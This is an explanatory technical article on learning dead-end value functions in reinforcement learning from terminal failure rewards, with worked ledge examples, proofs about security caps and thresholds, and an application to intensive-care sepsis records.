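# Learning dead-end value functions from terminal failure rewards, and the security condition on policies

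## Dead-ends and why an agent needs a separate estimate of failure

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. A dead-end is a situation from which the agent will eventually fail whatever it does, though the failure may be many steps away. For example, a robot that has stepped off a table can still move its legs as it falls, but it receives no failure signal until it hits the floor.

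That delay makes dead-ends hard to learn about. The agent gets a signal only at the end, and many irrelevant actions may separate it from the step that made failure unavoidable. Between 2018 and 2021, Mehdi Fatemi, a researcher at Microsoft, and several co-authors developed a way to find that step. In addition to what it learns about its task, the agent learns a second function that estimates only the chance of failure. That estimate limits how often the agent may take each action.

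### Reinforcement learning in brief

The method uses standard parts, which a small example can show. A robot has to cross a narrow ledge to a platform at the far end. The ledge has two positions, and beside it a slope of loose gravel runs down to the ground. These places are the states. The robot's actions at each position on the ledge are to walk, run or step sideways. The transition probability $T(s,a,s')$ is the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The numbers in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

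| Action on the ledge | One place forward | Onto the slope | Straight to the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Run | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Step sideways | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The platform is one place forward from the second position. On the slope, the robot's actions have no effect. At each step it slides to the ground with probability 0.1 and otherwise stays on the slope. Each attempt, called an episode, ends when the robot reaches the platform or the ground. This model is a Markov decision process because the next state depends only on the current state and action.

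A policy, $\pi(s,a)$, is the probability that the agent chooses action $a$ in state $s$. A robot that chooses at random among three actions, each with probability one third, follows the uniform policy. After every step the agent receives a number called the reward. Suppose the reward is 1 for arriving on the platform and 0 for everything else. The return is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards reduced by a discount $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 on the third step adds 0.81 to the return.

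The action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$ from then on. The optimal version, $Q^*$, assumes the best possible behaviour afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which ties the value of an action to the values available one step later:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\,]$$

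With no discounting ($\gamma = 1$), walking from the second position on the ledge is worth 0.9, because it earns the reward of 1 nine times in ten. Walking from the first position is worth 0.9 times 0.9, or 0.81.

A real agent rarely knows the transition probabilities, so it cannot solve this equation directly. Q-learning instead learns from sampled steps. After each step, the agent moves its estimate for the action it took a small fraction of the way towards the sum of the reward it received and the discounted best estimate at the new state. If all estimates start at zero and the fraction is one tenth, the first time the robot walks from the second position onto the platform, its estimate for that action rises to 0.1. The estimate for the first position stays at zero until the robot passes that way again, when it rises only to 0.01.

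Q-learning is also off-policy, because the target in each update uses the value of the best next action, whatever the agent does next. An agent can therefore follow one policy while learning the values of another, or learn from records of another agent's behaviour. It can also learn two value functions with different rewards from the same experience, and a separate estimate of failure depends on this.

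### What counts as a dead-end

An undesired terminal state is an end state that counts as failure and gives the agent a signal on entry. In the ledge example, this is the ground. Which end states count as failures is partly the designer's choice. *Secure Exploration For Reinforcement Learning* (Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri, 2020), a Microsoft patent application, includes losing a game, losing a life, and even a draw, since a draw also keeps the agent from the highest return.

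A dead-end is a non-terminal state from which every policy reaches an undesired terminal state with probability one. The slope is a dead-end. The second position is not, because a robot that walks from there will usually get across, even though one that always steps sideways is certain to fall. The second position would still not be a dead-end if a gale cut the chance of crossing to one in a thousand, because failure would not be certain under every policy.

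In *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues (2019) describe an agent that keeps interacting with its environment after entering a dead-end, where every choice eventually leads to failure. In their conference slides, they assume a signal when the agent enters an undesired terminal state but do not assume one for dead-ends, which may occur long before the failure. On the gravel slope, failure comes an average of ten steps after the agent enters the dead-end, and in about one case in eight it takes more than twenty.

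The published definitions differ slightly. Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri's formal version also requires that the agent collect no positive reward on entering a dead-end or at any point afterwards. If the robot could pick up a coin on its way down, the slope would not count as a dead-end under this definition. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) drops this condition and requires only that the bad outcome be unavoidable, which is the better definition for anyone who cares about the failure itself. The patent application also refers to a "bounded" number of steps before failure. Read strictly, that would exclude the 2021 paper's own toy example, a grid world named Life-Gate, in which an agent on a dead-end square moves towards a "death gate" with probability 0.7 at each step and otherwise stays put. Neither Life-Gate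 nor the slope has a bound on the number of steps, but both contain dead-ends because the agent eventually fails with probability one.

Every state the agent can reach from a dead-end is itself a dead-end or a terminal failure, and much of the later theory uses this property. To prove it, suppose that taking action $a$ in a dead-end $s$ leads with positive probability $p$ to a state $s'$ that is neither. Then $s'$ is either the good ending or a state from which some policy avoids failure with positive probability $q$, and we set $q = 1$ for the good ending. An agent that takes $a$ in $s$ and follows that policy from $s'$ avoids failure with probability at least $pq > 0$. This contradicts $s$ being a dead-end, so no such $s'$ exists. The same argument applies at each later state. Fatemi and colleagues reached the same result through value functions in 2021.

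Once an agent enters a dead-end, it cannot get back out and nothing it does there changes the outcome, so it has to act beforehand. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that the squares next to the dead-ends in Life-Gate are possibly the most critical ones to raise an alert about, because they may be the last places where a different action still helps.

Fatemi and colleagues define a rescue state, the counterpart of a dead-end, as one from which some policy reaches the good outcome with probability one. This is a weaker condition than being in a dead-end, because an agent in a rescue state still has to find the right actions and can leave by taking a wrong one, while no action gets an agent out of a dead-end.

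### The bridge effect

The original motive for the work was more the time an exploring agent loses in dead-ends than the harm they do. An agent that knows nothing about its environment has to try actions, and the simplest way is to choose them at random. Random exploration works poorly when there are many dead-ends and rewards are distant. Fatemi's team named this the bridge effect, after a game in which the agent must cross a bridge and every step off it leads to a fall of unknown length.

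Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri say a bridge effect exists if, under a uniform policy, the agent is less likely to reach a positive reward in $N$ steps than to enter a dead-end, for every whole number $N$ greater than 1. The ledge easily meets this condition. Averaging the three rows of the table shows that a robot choosing actions uniformly at random moves one place forward with probability 0.5, goes onto the slope with probability about 0.47, and drops straight to the ground with probability about 0.03. On a ledge of two positions, it reaches the platform one time in four and ends up on the slope about seven times in ten.

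If we lengthen the ledge to ten positions, the robot has to move forward ten times in a row, so its chance of reaching the platform is one in 1,024, while its chance of going onto the slope is about 93%. Each slide lasts ten steps on average, and the robot spends only about two steps on the ledge, so more than four fifths of its experience is wasted on sliding down gravel, where its actions have no effect.

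Ordinary Q-learning will still converge eventually. Its convergence guarantee requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, which random exploration does given enough time. The problem is that this can take too long. Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri speak of millions of training episodes for their own bridge game. In a simulator, those episodes take computing time. A physical robot, however, may break each time it falls off the table, and they point out that the cost of repairs could make conventional training impractical.

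### Why the task's own values are not enough

The agent might be able to infer the danger from the value function it is already learning, because the slope's true value for the task is zero and the ledge's is not.

Before the first success, every estimate is zero. On the ten-position ledge, a blind robot needs 1,024 attempts on average to reach the platform once, and until then its task values are the same for the slope as for a good position. The first success changes only the estimate for the last step. The improvement then travels back along the ledge one position at a time, and each time the robot has to get that far again. Meanwhile, every failed attempt ends with a clear signal, so the robot has plenty of evidence about what leads to the ground, but a task function with a reward only at the platform doesn't use it.

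Adding a penalty for failure to the task reward puts the evidence to use, but it combines two kinds of information in one number. With a reward of 1 for the platform and −1 for the ground, an action that succeeds half the time and fails half the time has a value of zero, and so does an action that the robot has never tried. Discounting also makes the values a poor measure of danger. If the reward is again 1 for success alone and $\gamma = 0.9$, a position from which the robot is certain to arrive on its fortieth step has a value of about 0.016. A position from which it arrives on the next step one time in ten, and otherwise falls, has a value of 0.1. The second position's higher value is correct for the task as the designer has set it, but it makes the task values useless as a guide to danger.

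The agent therefore needs a separate value function for failure, with its own reward and discount. The reward is −1 on entering an undesired terminal state and 0 otherwise, and the optimal values, with the sign reversed, are probabilities of failure. The reward for reaching the platform does not affect these values, and distance affects them only through the risk of falling on the way. On a ledge of ten positions, even a robot that always walks falls about 65% of the time, but extra steps on safe ground would not increase that probability. The agent can begin to learn this function from its first fall.

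### From exploration to medical records

The idea goes back at least to 31 August 2018, the filing date of a provisional patent application that lists Harm van Seijen and Fatemi (under his full surname, Fatemi Booshehri) as inventors. Fatemi, Shikhar Sharma, van Seijen and Samira Ebrahimi Kahou presented the theory at the International Conference on Machine Learning in June 2019, with experiments that included the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The full patent application followed a year after the provisional one, and the patent office granted the patent in March 2023. Both the paper and the patent are about exploration, where the agent is free to try things and the failure estimate steers it away from hopeless regions. Later authors have kept to that use. For instance, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) combines dead-end detection with a mechanism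 that corrects the agent's behaviour before it enters a dead-end. It makes the stricter assumption that an episode ends within a fixed number of steps after the agent reaches one.

The patent application already mentions drug treatment as a possible use, but the 2021 paper adapted the method to it. Because nobody may explore freely on patients, Fatemi and colleagues trained on existing hospital records of intensive-care patients with sepsis. They asked which treatments to avoid instead of which to give, and they argue that this question needs less evidence. Identifying the best treatment requires knowing how all the alternatives would have turned out, which records of ordinary care do not contain. But if a treatment has often ended badly for patients in a certain condition, that may be enough to know that it tends to.

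Fatemi and colleagues also distinguish their work from a 2019 paper by Alexander Irpan and colleagues on judging policies from recorded data. That paper sorted states into feasible ones and "catastrophic" ones, from which success is impossible, which is close to the idea of a dead-end. Irpan's group used the classification to rank whole policies, whereas Fatemi and colleagues want an estimate for each action, so that someone can act on it before the patient can no longer be helped.

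The argument from evidence is plausible, but exploration can't correct the errors of a function trained on fixed records. An exploring agent that wrongly judges an action safe will eventually try it, fail, and lower its estimate. With fixed records, if there are few cases of a treatment in a given condition, the function's estimate for that treatment may be wrong and stay wrong.

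## Setting up the failure reward and reading the values as probabilities

The failure value function has the same definition whether it is learned by an exploring agent or from old records, although the training differs. The designer copies the decision process that describes the task and changes only the reward and the discount. The states, actions and transition probabilities stay the same, so everything the agent experiences in the task also counts as experience in the copy, and the program records two rewards for each step instead of one. Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri call the copy the exploration MDP, while Fatemi and colleagues write it as $\mathcal{M}_D$ and its optimal action values as $Q_D^*$.

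### The reward

The copy has four rules:

1. A transition into an undesired terminal state earns −1.
2. Every other transition earns 0, including a step into the good ending and a step into a dead-end.
3. The discount is 1, so a distant failure counts as much as a near one.
4. Every terminal state has the value 0, because no reward can follow it.

With these rules the Bellman equation becomes

$$Q_D^*(s,a) = \sum_{s'} [\,r_D(s,a,s') + V_D^*(s')\,]\;T(s,a,s')$$

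where $r_D$ is the new reward and $V_D^*(s')$ is the value of the next state. A non-terminal state's value is the largest of its action values, which is the value of the safest action there.

To keep the calculations short, this example uses a smaller ledge with a single position, L. Running is also riskier than before. From L, walking takes the robot to the platform with probability 0.9 and onto the slope, D, with probability 0.1. Running takes it onto the slope with probability 0.5 and straight to the ground with probability 0.1, and leaves it at L with probability 0.4. Jumping always lands it on the slope. The slope works as before, with a 0.1 chance of reaching the ground at each step.

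The patent application contradicts itself about the reward for entering a dead-end, which could mislead someone implementing the method. In one passage, that reward settles between −1 and 0 during training, depending on the number of steps before failure. But the update rule gives a reward of 0 for every step that does not end in failure. The update rule is the one to follow, because the danger of a dead-end appears in its value. Without discounting, that value does not depend on the number of steps before failure.

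The values can be read as probabilities only if every reward other than the −1 is zero. Designers often add a small cost for every step so that an agent will hurry. With a cost of 0.01 per step, the slope would have a value of −1.1 instead of −1, because a slide lasts ten steps on average. Step costs can also put states in the wrong order. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (2012) considers agents that pay ordinary costs on the way to a goal and a fixed penalty for a dead-end. It describes a state from which the agent has a small chance $\epsilon$ of avoiding the dead-end, but which still costs $\epsilon$ more than the dead-end. A larger penalty does not help, because the difference stays at $\epsilon$.

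The fourth rule mostly requires careful programming. In its Q-learning update, Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri's program replaces the best next estimate with 0 when the next state is a failure, but not when it is the good ending. This does no harm in a table that starts at zero, because the robot never acts on the platform, so the platform's entries stay at zero. But a neural network produces some number for every state, so the program has to put in the 0 at both endings.

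When an episode stops for an outside reason, the program should keep using its value estimate for the state where the episode stopped. Suppose a simulator cuts off every slide after twenty steps, and the program instead treats the cut as an ending without failure. About one slide in eight lasts longer than twenty steps, so the slope's value would settle near −0.88, as if one robot in eight escaped.

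With recorded data, the designer also has to decide which event counts as the failure. Fatemi and colleagues use the last recorded observation of a patient who died, so the values they learn refer to that observation. It may come hours or days before biological death, for example when a patient asks for treatment to stop.

### Why the values are probabilities

An episode can enter a terminal state only once. Under the four rules, its return is therefore −1 if it ends in failure and 0 otherwise. A quantity that equals −1 with probability $p$ and 0 the rest of the time has an average of $-p$, so for any policy $\pi$

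$$Q_D^\pi(s,a) = -\Pr(\text{failure after taking } a \text{ in } s \text{ and then following } \pi).$$

The optimal function is the largest of these values over all policies. Since they are all negative or zero, the largest belongs to the policy with the smallest chance of failure:

$$-Q_D^*(s,a) = \min_\pi \Pr(\text{failure after taking } a \text{ in } s \text{ and then following } \pi).$$

The same quantities appear in work on other problems. *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines the probability that an episode ends in a failure state under a given policy, which is $-V_D^\pi$. *Safe Dynamic Programming* (2021) calls the probability of hitting a forbidden set of states before a target set the "safety function", so a high value means danger. The minimum of this function over policies corresponds to $-V_D^*$, and the paper obtains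 it as the limit of an iterative calculation.

If all estimates start at zero and we apply the Bellman equation repeatedly, the slope's value is −0.1 after one round, −0.19 after two and $-(1-0.9^n)$ after $n$. The value after $n$ rounds is the negative of the probability of reaching the ground within $n$ steps. It is about −0.65 after ten rounds and doesn't pass −0.99 until round 44, so stopping early makes the slope look safer than it is.

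### The value −1 occurs exactly at dead-ends

Fatemi and colleagues' first lemma is that $V_D^*(s) = -1$ if and only if the non-terminal state $s$ is a dead-end.

Suppose first that $s$ is a dead-end. Every policy then fails with probability one, whatever action it starts with. The expected return is therefore −1, so $Q_D^*(s,a) = -1$ for every action $a$ and $V_D^*(s) = -1$.

Suppose that $V_D^*(s) = -1$. This is the highest expected return that any policy can achieve from $s$, and no return is lower than −1, so every policy has an expected return of exactly −1. This is possible only if every policy fails with probability one from $s$, which makes $s$ a dead-end by definition.

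The proof in the 2021 paper uses the Bellman equation instead. It takes longer, but it also shows where an action with a value of −1 can lead. Let $G$ be the set of good endings and $N$ the set of non-terminal states with values above −1. Any other next state adds its whole probability to the negative total: a failure does so through its reward, and a state with a value of −1 does so through its value. Since the transition probabilities add up to one, an action with $Q_D^*(s,a) = -1$ satisfies

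$$-1 = -1 + \sum_{s' \in G} T(s,a,s') + \sum_{s' \in N} T(s,a,s')\,[\,1 + V_D^*(s')\,].$$

No term in the two sums can be negative, so they must all be zero. For states in $N$, the factor $1 + V_D^*(s')$ is positive, so the probability of reaching them must be zero. The action therefore never leads to the good ending or to a state from which the agent might still avoid failure. An action has value −1 exactly when it is certain to lead to a dead-end or to immediate failure.

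In a dead-end, every action has a value of −1. Jumping from L has this value, but that does not make L a dead-end, because the robot can walk instead.

The slope illustrates the lemma. If $q$ is the value of any action there, then

$$q = 0.1 \times (-1) + 0.9 \times q,$$

and the solution is $q = -1$. If the chance of reaching the ground were only 0.01 per step, a slide would last a hundred steps on average, and $q$ would still be −1.

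### What makes up the value of an action

Outside dead-ends, an action's value can combine several sources of risk. The second lemma separates them according to the state that comes next.

| Next state | Reward | Value of next state | Total contribution to $Q_D^*(s,a)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead-end | 0 | −1 | $-P_D(s,a)$ |
| Undesired terminal state | −1 | 0 | $-F_D(s,a)$ |
| Good ending | 0 | 0 | 0 |
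| Any other state | 0 | $V_D^*(s')$ | $-M_D(s,a)$ |

Here $P_D$ is the probability that the action leads at once to a dead-end, and $F_D$ is the probability that it leads at once to terminal failure. $M_D$ is the probability that it leads elsewhere and the episode still ends in failure, even though the agent behaves as safely as possible from then on. In symbols,

$$M_D(s,a) = \sum_{\text{other } s'} T(s,a,s')\,[\,-V_D^*(s')\,].$$

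The bracket is the least probability of failure from $s'$, and the sum weights it by the chance of getting there. Adding up the last column of the table and reversing the sign gives the lemma:

$$-Q_D^* = P_D + F_D + M_D \quad \text{for every state and action.}$$

For the ledge, the value of walking is $0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times (-1) = -0.1$, and the value of jumping is −1. Running takes one more step, because the robot may still be at L afterwards and the value of L depends on its best action. But the slope and the ground already bring the value of running down to −0.6, and nothing later can raise it, since no reward is positive. Walking is therefore the safest action at L, which gives $V_D^*(L) = -0.1$ and

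$$Q_D^*(L,\text{run}) = 0.5 \times (-1) + 0.1 \times (-1) + 0.4 \times (-0.1) = -0.64.$$

| Action at L | $P_D$ | $F_D$ | $M_D$ | $Q_D^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Run | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.04 | −0.64 |
| Jump | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

An agent that learns $Q_D^*$ from experience gets only the total risk, and different combinations of immediate and later risk can have nearly the same total. On the ten-position ledge, walking from the first position has a value of about −0.65, close to the value of running from L. When the robot walks, its chance of going straight onto the slope is only 0.1. The other 0.55 is $M_D$, the risk from the nine positions still ahead.

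$Q_D^*$ therefore gives only an upper limit on the immediate danger, $P_D + F_D$. *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) states this limit as $-Q_D(s,a) \geq P_D(s,a) + F_D(s,a)$. It holds for the exact optimal values because $M_D$ cannot be negative, and it is why $Q_D^*$ can be used to cap the policy even when the three parts are unknown.

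### The value is a lower limit on the actual risk

Fatemi and colleagues describe $-Q_D^*(s,a)$ as the "minimum probability of a negative outcome". The minimum is over every policy the agent might follow after the action. Any policy fails at least that often and may fail much more often.

Running from L shows how large the difference can be. Its value of −0.64 corresponds to a 36% chance of success, but running never takes the robot to the platform. The robot succeeds only if it is still at L after running (probability 0.4) and then walks across (probability 0.9). A robot that keeps running fails with probability one. If it runs once and afterwards chooses uniformly at random among the three actions, it fails about 86% of the time.

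For exact values, the two limits fit together as

$$P_D(s,a) + F_D(s,a) \;\leq\; -Q_D^*(s,a) \;\leq\; -Q_D^\pi(s,a).$$

With the uniform policy, the figures for running are 0.6, 0.64 and 0.86.

A low value is therefore stronger evidence of danger than a high value is of safety. If the exact value of an action is −0.64, the chance of failure is at least 64% whatever the agent does later. A value of −0.1 means only that some policy would keep the chance down to 10%, and the agent may not know that policy. If a treatment has a value of −0.1, one in ten patients given it in the same state would die even if every later treatment were the safest available. The value does not predict the death rate on a real ward, where later decisions will sometimes be worse. To estimate the risk under those decisions, a designer would have to learn the values of the policy in use, $Q_D^\pi$.

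### A second function for success

Fatemi and colleagues pair the failure function with a counterpart for success, $Q_R$. They define it on another undiscounted copy of the decision process, in which a transition into the good ending earns 1 and every other transition earns 0. By the same argument about returns, $Q_R^*(s,a)$ is the greatest probability of reaching the good ending after action $a$. It also has three parts. $F_R$ is the chance of reaching the good ending at once, and $P_R$ is the chance of moving to a rescue state, from which some policy is certain to succeed. $M_R$ is the chance of going elsewhere and still succeeding under the best future behaviour.

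The value $V_R^*(s)$ is 1 exactly when the non-terminal state $s$ is a rescue state. The proof in the 2021 paper considers only a single path that leads to the good ending with probability one, but the result holds more generally. Suppose a robot on a safe route moves forward with probability 0.9 at each step and otherwise stays put. No single sequence of steps is certain, but the robot is sure to arrive eventually, so it is in a rescue state. The lemma still holds because $V_R^*(s)$ is the highest probability of success that any policy achieves, and it equals 1 exactly when some policy is certain to succeed.

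On the ledge, $Q_R^*$ is 0.9 for walking, 0.36 for running and 0 for jumping. L is not a rescue state, because even the best action there fails one time in ten. The three values also equal $1 + Q_D^*$, which Fatemi and colleagues call the "maximum hope of a positive outcome". The two quantities are equal whenever every policy is sure to end in success or failure, because the policy that fails least often then succeeds most often.

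They can disagree when the agent can avoid both failure and success. Suppose there is a cave beside the ledge where the robot is safe but from which it can never reach the platform. In the cave, $V_D^* = 0$ and $V_R^* = 0$, so $1 + V_D^*$ is 1 although the robot cannot succeed. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) notes that, in general, success implies avoiding failure, but not the reverse. With a reward only for success, the value is zero both where failure is unavoidable and where the agent can stay safe but cannot complete its task.

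A dead-end must therefore have a success value of zero, but a state with that value may not be a dead-end, depending on the definition. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) defines a dead-end as a state from which no policy has any chance of reaching the goal. It finds such states with a cost of −1 for arriving at the goal and 0 for every other step, which is the success reward with its sign reversed. The cave is a dead-end under that definition but not under Fatemi and colleagues', because the robot does not fail there.

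The second function is useful when both functions are estimates, though Fatemi and colleagues acknowledge that it would add nothing to the search for dead-ends given the exact $Q_D^*$ and a correct threshold. If both tables start at zero, an action the agent has never tried has the values (0, 0). An action that always leads to failure approaches (−1, 0), and one that succeeds half the time approaches (−0.5, 0.5). The pair therefore distinguishes an untried action from an even gamble, which a single combined reward cannot do.

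Comparing $Q_D$ and $Q_R$ also helps check training. If every policy is sure to end in success or failure, $1 + Q_D$ and $Q_R$ should converge to the same number, so a wide gap between them means at least one estimate is still wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence because both estimates can have the same error.

Fatemi and colleagues' experiment with the grid world Life-Gate shows how a second estimate can prevent a false alarm. They trained both functions with Q-learning and stopped before the values had fully converged. Errors in $V_R$ made one corner of the grid falsely look like a dead-end. A rule that required only a low estimated chance of success would have flagged that corner, but their rule also requires a high estimated chance of failure. Killian and colleagues describe the same rule for actions, advising against one only when both $Q_D$ and $Q_R$ are at or below their thresholds.

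This confirmation helps only against false alarms. Both functions learn from the same experience, so a gap in the data can cause errors in both. Overestimation, a common error in deep reinforcement learning, makes failure look less likely and success more likely. Fatemi and colleagues expect it to produce fewer false alarms but more missed dangers. Requiring both values to be low before giving a warning makes missed dangers even more likely, because an error in either function is enough to prevent the warning.

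## Restricting a policy: the security condition, caps and thresholds

The values in $Q_D^*$ measure how dangerous each action is, but an agent still needs a rule for acting on them. If an exploring agent always took the safest action, it would never learn where the others lead. Fatemi's group therefore lets the agent take dangerous actions but limits how often it may choose each one.

### The security condition

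In the 2019 version, Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri call an exploration policy $\eta$ secure if, for every $\lambda$ between 0 and 1,

$$P_D(s,a) \geq 1-\lambda \;\implies\; \eta(s,a) \leq \lambda.$$

For example, if an action leads to a dead-end at least 80% of the time, the agent may choose it at most 20% of the time.

Fatemi and colleagues changed two things in 2021. They used $\lambda$ for the danger itself instead of the probability that the agent may still give the action, and they added the chance of immediate failure:

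$$P_D(s,a) + F_D(s,a) \geq \lambda \;\implies\; \pi(s,a) \leq 1-\lambda.$$

The new meaning of $\lambda$ changes only the notation, although readers comparing the two versions can easily confuse the meanings. The extra term changes what the agent may do. If an action drops the robot straight to the ground, $P_D$ is zero because the ground is a terminal state and so not a dead-end. The 2019 condition would therefore let the robot choose this action every time. Running from L has a 0.5 chance of leading to the slope and a 0.1 chance of leading to the ground, so the extra term lowers the limit on the probability of choosing to run from 0.5 to 0.4.

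Because the condition has to hold for every $\lambda$, the strictest case is the one where $\lambda$ equals the danger. The whole family of conditions therefore comes down to one inequality:

$$\pi(s,a) \leq 1 - P_D(s,a) - F_D(s,a).$$

Fatemi and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to apply the condition directly, because nobody knows its right-hand side. To compute it, the designer would need a list of all the dead-ends and the transition probabilities into them.

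Looking at an action's immediate results is not enough either. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on models that turn images and instructions into robot movements, proves this for a rule that chooses among candidate actions. Two candidates can have the same likelihood, immediate reward and immediate cost, although only one can still lead to safe success. Any rule that uses only those quantities ranks them equally. The same problem occurs in the ledge example, where a step forward from the first of two positions and a step onto the slope both earn nothing, and neither ends the episode.

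### Why the cap enforces the condition

The failure value function supplies the missing information. The security cap on an action is $1 + Q_D^*(s,a)$, and the theorem is that a policy satisfies the security condition for every $\lambda$ if it never exceeds its caps:

$$\pi(s,a) \leq 1 + Q_D^*(s,a) \quad \text{for every state and action.}$$

The proof uses the three parts of the value, $-Q_D^* = P_D + F_D + M_D$. Take any $\lambda$ for which $P_D(s,a) + F_D(s,a) \geq \lambda$. Since $M_D$ is a probability, it cannot be negative, so

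$$1 + Q_D^* = 1 - (P_D + F_D) - M_D \;\leq\; 1 - (P_D + F_D) \;\leq\; 1 - \lambda,$$

where every term refers to the same state and action. A policy that stays under the cap therefore gives the action a probability of at most $1-\lambda$, as the condition requires.

The cap doesn't contain $\lambda$, so the designer never has to choose a level of danger or find the largest one that applies. The agent needs only $Q_D^*$, which it can learn from failures without knowing which states are dead-ends.

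Obeying the cap is sufficient to meet the security condition, but the cap can be much stricter than necessary. It is lower than the limit the condition sets by exactly $M_D$, the risk that remains after a step that was itself safe. At L the difference is small, since the cap on running is 0.36 and the condition allows 0.4. The difference is large on the ten-position ledge, where the condition allows the robot to walk from the first position with probability 0.9 but the cap is only 0.35.

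### The secure random walk

A cap only sets an upper limit, so many policies can satisfy it. Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri's simplest choice is the secure random walk, which makes each action's probability proportional to its cap:

$$\eta(s,a) = \frac{1 + Q_D(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} [\,1 + Q_D(s,a')\,]}.$$

If all estimates start at zero, every cap is 1 and the robot begins with a uniform random policy. The inventors call this a "presumption of innocence". As failures lower an action's value, the robot chooses it less often. The formula does not include the task reward, so the robot still chooses at random among actions that seem equally safe.

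At L, the exact values are −0.1, −0.64 and −1, so the caps are 0.9, 0.36 and 0. Their sum is 1.26, and dividing each cap by it gives the probabilities in the last column.

| Action at L | Limit under the 2019 condition | Limit under the 2021 condition | Security cap | Secure random walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.714 |
| Run | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.286 |
| Jump | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

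The robot stops jumping altogether and walks about five times in seven, and no probability exceeds its limit.

The 2019 paper by Fatemi and colleagues claims more broadly that using the value function to cap "any" given exploration policy is guaranteed to make it secure. Whether it does depends on where the removed probability goes. Suppose a robot at L runs with probability 0.8 and walks with probability 0.2. Cutting running to its cap of 0.36 leaves a total of 0.56. If the program then rescales both probabilities to sum to one, running rises to 0.64 and exceeds its cap. The program should instead give the spare 0.44 to actions that are still below their caps. Here walking can take all of it, which raises walking to 0.64, well under its cap of 0.9.

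This redistribution always works when the caps in a state sum to at least one. If they sum to less, no policy can stay under all of them, because the action probabilities must sum to one.

### When the caps sum to less than one

Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri state that the secure random walk guarantees the security condition. The secure random walk divides each action's cap by $S$, the sum of the caps in that state, to get the action's probability. The guarantee holds when $S$ is at least 1, because every probability is then at or below its cap. If $S$ is between 0 and 1, however, every action with a nonzero cap gets a probability above its cap.

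One perfectly safe action is enough to avoid the problem, since its cap alone is 1. The claim is therefore correct on a bridge where a step forward never fails, however many ways there are to fall off, but it is not correct in general. Suppose a state has only two actions, which fail immediately with probabilities 0.8 and 0.9. Their caps are 0.2 and 0.1, which sum to 0.3. A policy's probabilities must sum to 1, so no policy can meet the condition in this state. The secure random walk chooses the first action with probability 2/3, more than three times its cap.

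The ten-position ledge is a milder case. At the first position, the caps are about 0.35 for walking, 0.23 for running and 0 for stepping sideways, or 0.58 in total. The secure random walk chooses walking with probability 0.6 and running with probability 0.4, which exceeds both caps. It still satisfies the security condition, because the immediate dangers of 0.1 and 0.4 allow probabilities of up to 0.9 and 0.6. A policy above its caps therefore loses the theorem's guarantee but may still be secure.

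In a dead-end, every cap is zero, so the formula would divide by zero. The patent application's program instead chooses uniformly at random among the actions. Strictly speaking, this violates the security condition, which would require every action to have probability zero, but no choice of action can change the outcome.

Oddly, the condition also rules out the safest policy at L, which is to walk every time and fails 10% of the time. Walking has an immediate danger of 0.1, so a secure policy may walk at most 90% of the time. Jumping is ruled out, so the robot has to run the remaining 10% of the time. This is the safest policy that the condition allows, and it fails about 15.6% of the time. The secure random walk fails about 27% of the time. In general, the condition prevents an agent from always taking the safest action if that action carries any immediate danger.

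That may be acceptable for exploration. Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri point out that the exploration policy is not meant to be optimal for avoiding failure, because it has to keep trying things, and they train a separate greedy policy for the task. The condition makes less sense as a rule for an agent that has finished learning, or for a doctor. If every treatment for a patient has some chance of leading to a dead-end, we would not want the doctor to sometimes give the second-best one just to satisfy the condition. In that setting, the caps are more useful for comparing treatments than as literal limits on how often to give each.

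The success function $Q_R^*$ leads to a similar difficulty when used as a lower limit. Fatemi and colleagues prove that if $\pi(s,a) \geq Q_R^*(s,a)$, then the policy gives at least probability $\lambda$ to any action that leads to a rescue state or the good ending with probability at least $\lambda$. The proof is correct, but a policy can meet all the lower limits only if they sum to at most one. At L they are 0.9, 0.36 and 0, the same as the caps, and they sum to 1.26, so no policy can meet them all. Where the caps and lower limits are equal, a policy can satisfy both only if each set sums to exactly one. Fatemi and colleagues use the result to confirm that a treatment should be avoided, which doesn't require a policy that meets every lower limit.

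### Removing actions below a threshold

Instead of capping an action's probability, we can forbid the action outright when its value is below a threshold $\delta_D$. At L, a threshold of −0.8 removes jumping and leaves walking and running, while −0.5 leaves only walking. The agent can then follow any policy over the remaining actions, including one that always takes the same action.

In a process with finitely many states and actions, there is always a threshold that removes the actions that are certain to be fatal and no others. By the gap theorem, there is some $\delta_D$ between −1 and 0 such that every action has a value of either exactly −1 or at least $\delta_D$. This holds because every action that is not certain to lead to a dead-end or to immediate failure has a value greater than −1. There are finitely many such values, so the smallest is also greater than −1, and any $\delta_D$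 strictly between −1 and that smallest value works. At L, the smallest such value is −0.64, so every threshold between −1 and −0.64 separates jumping from the other actions.

Fatemi and colleagues' proof needs a small correction. It takes the largest total risk over all actions in all states that are not dead-ends. This includes jumping from L, which has a total risk of 1, so it leaves no room for a threshold. The proof works if the maximum excludes actions that are certain to be fatal, an exception their theorem already makes.

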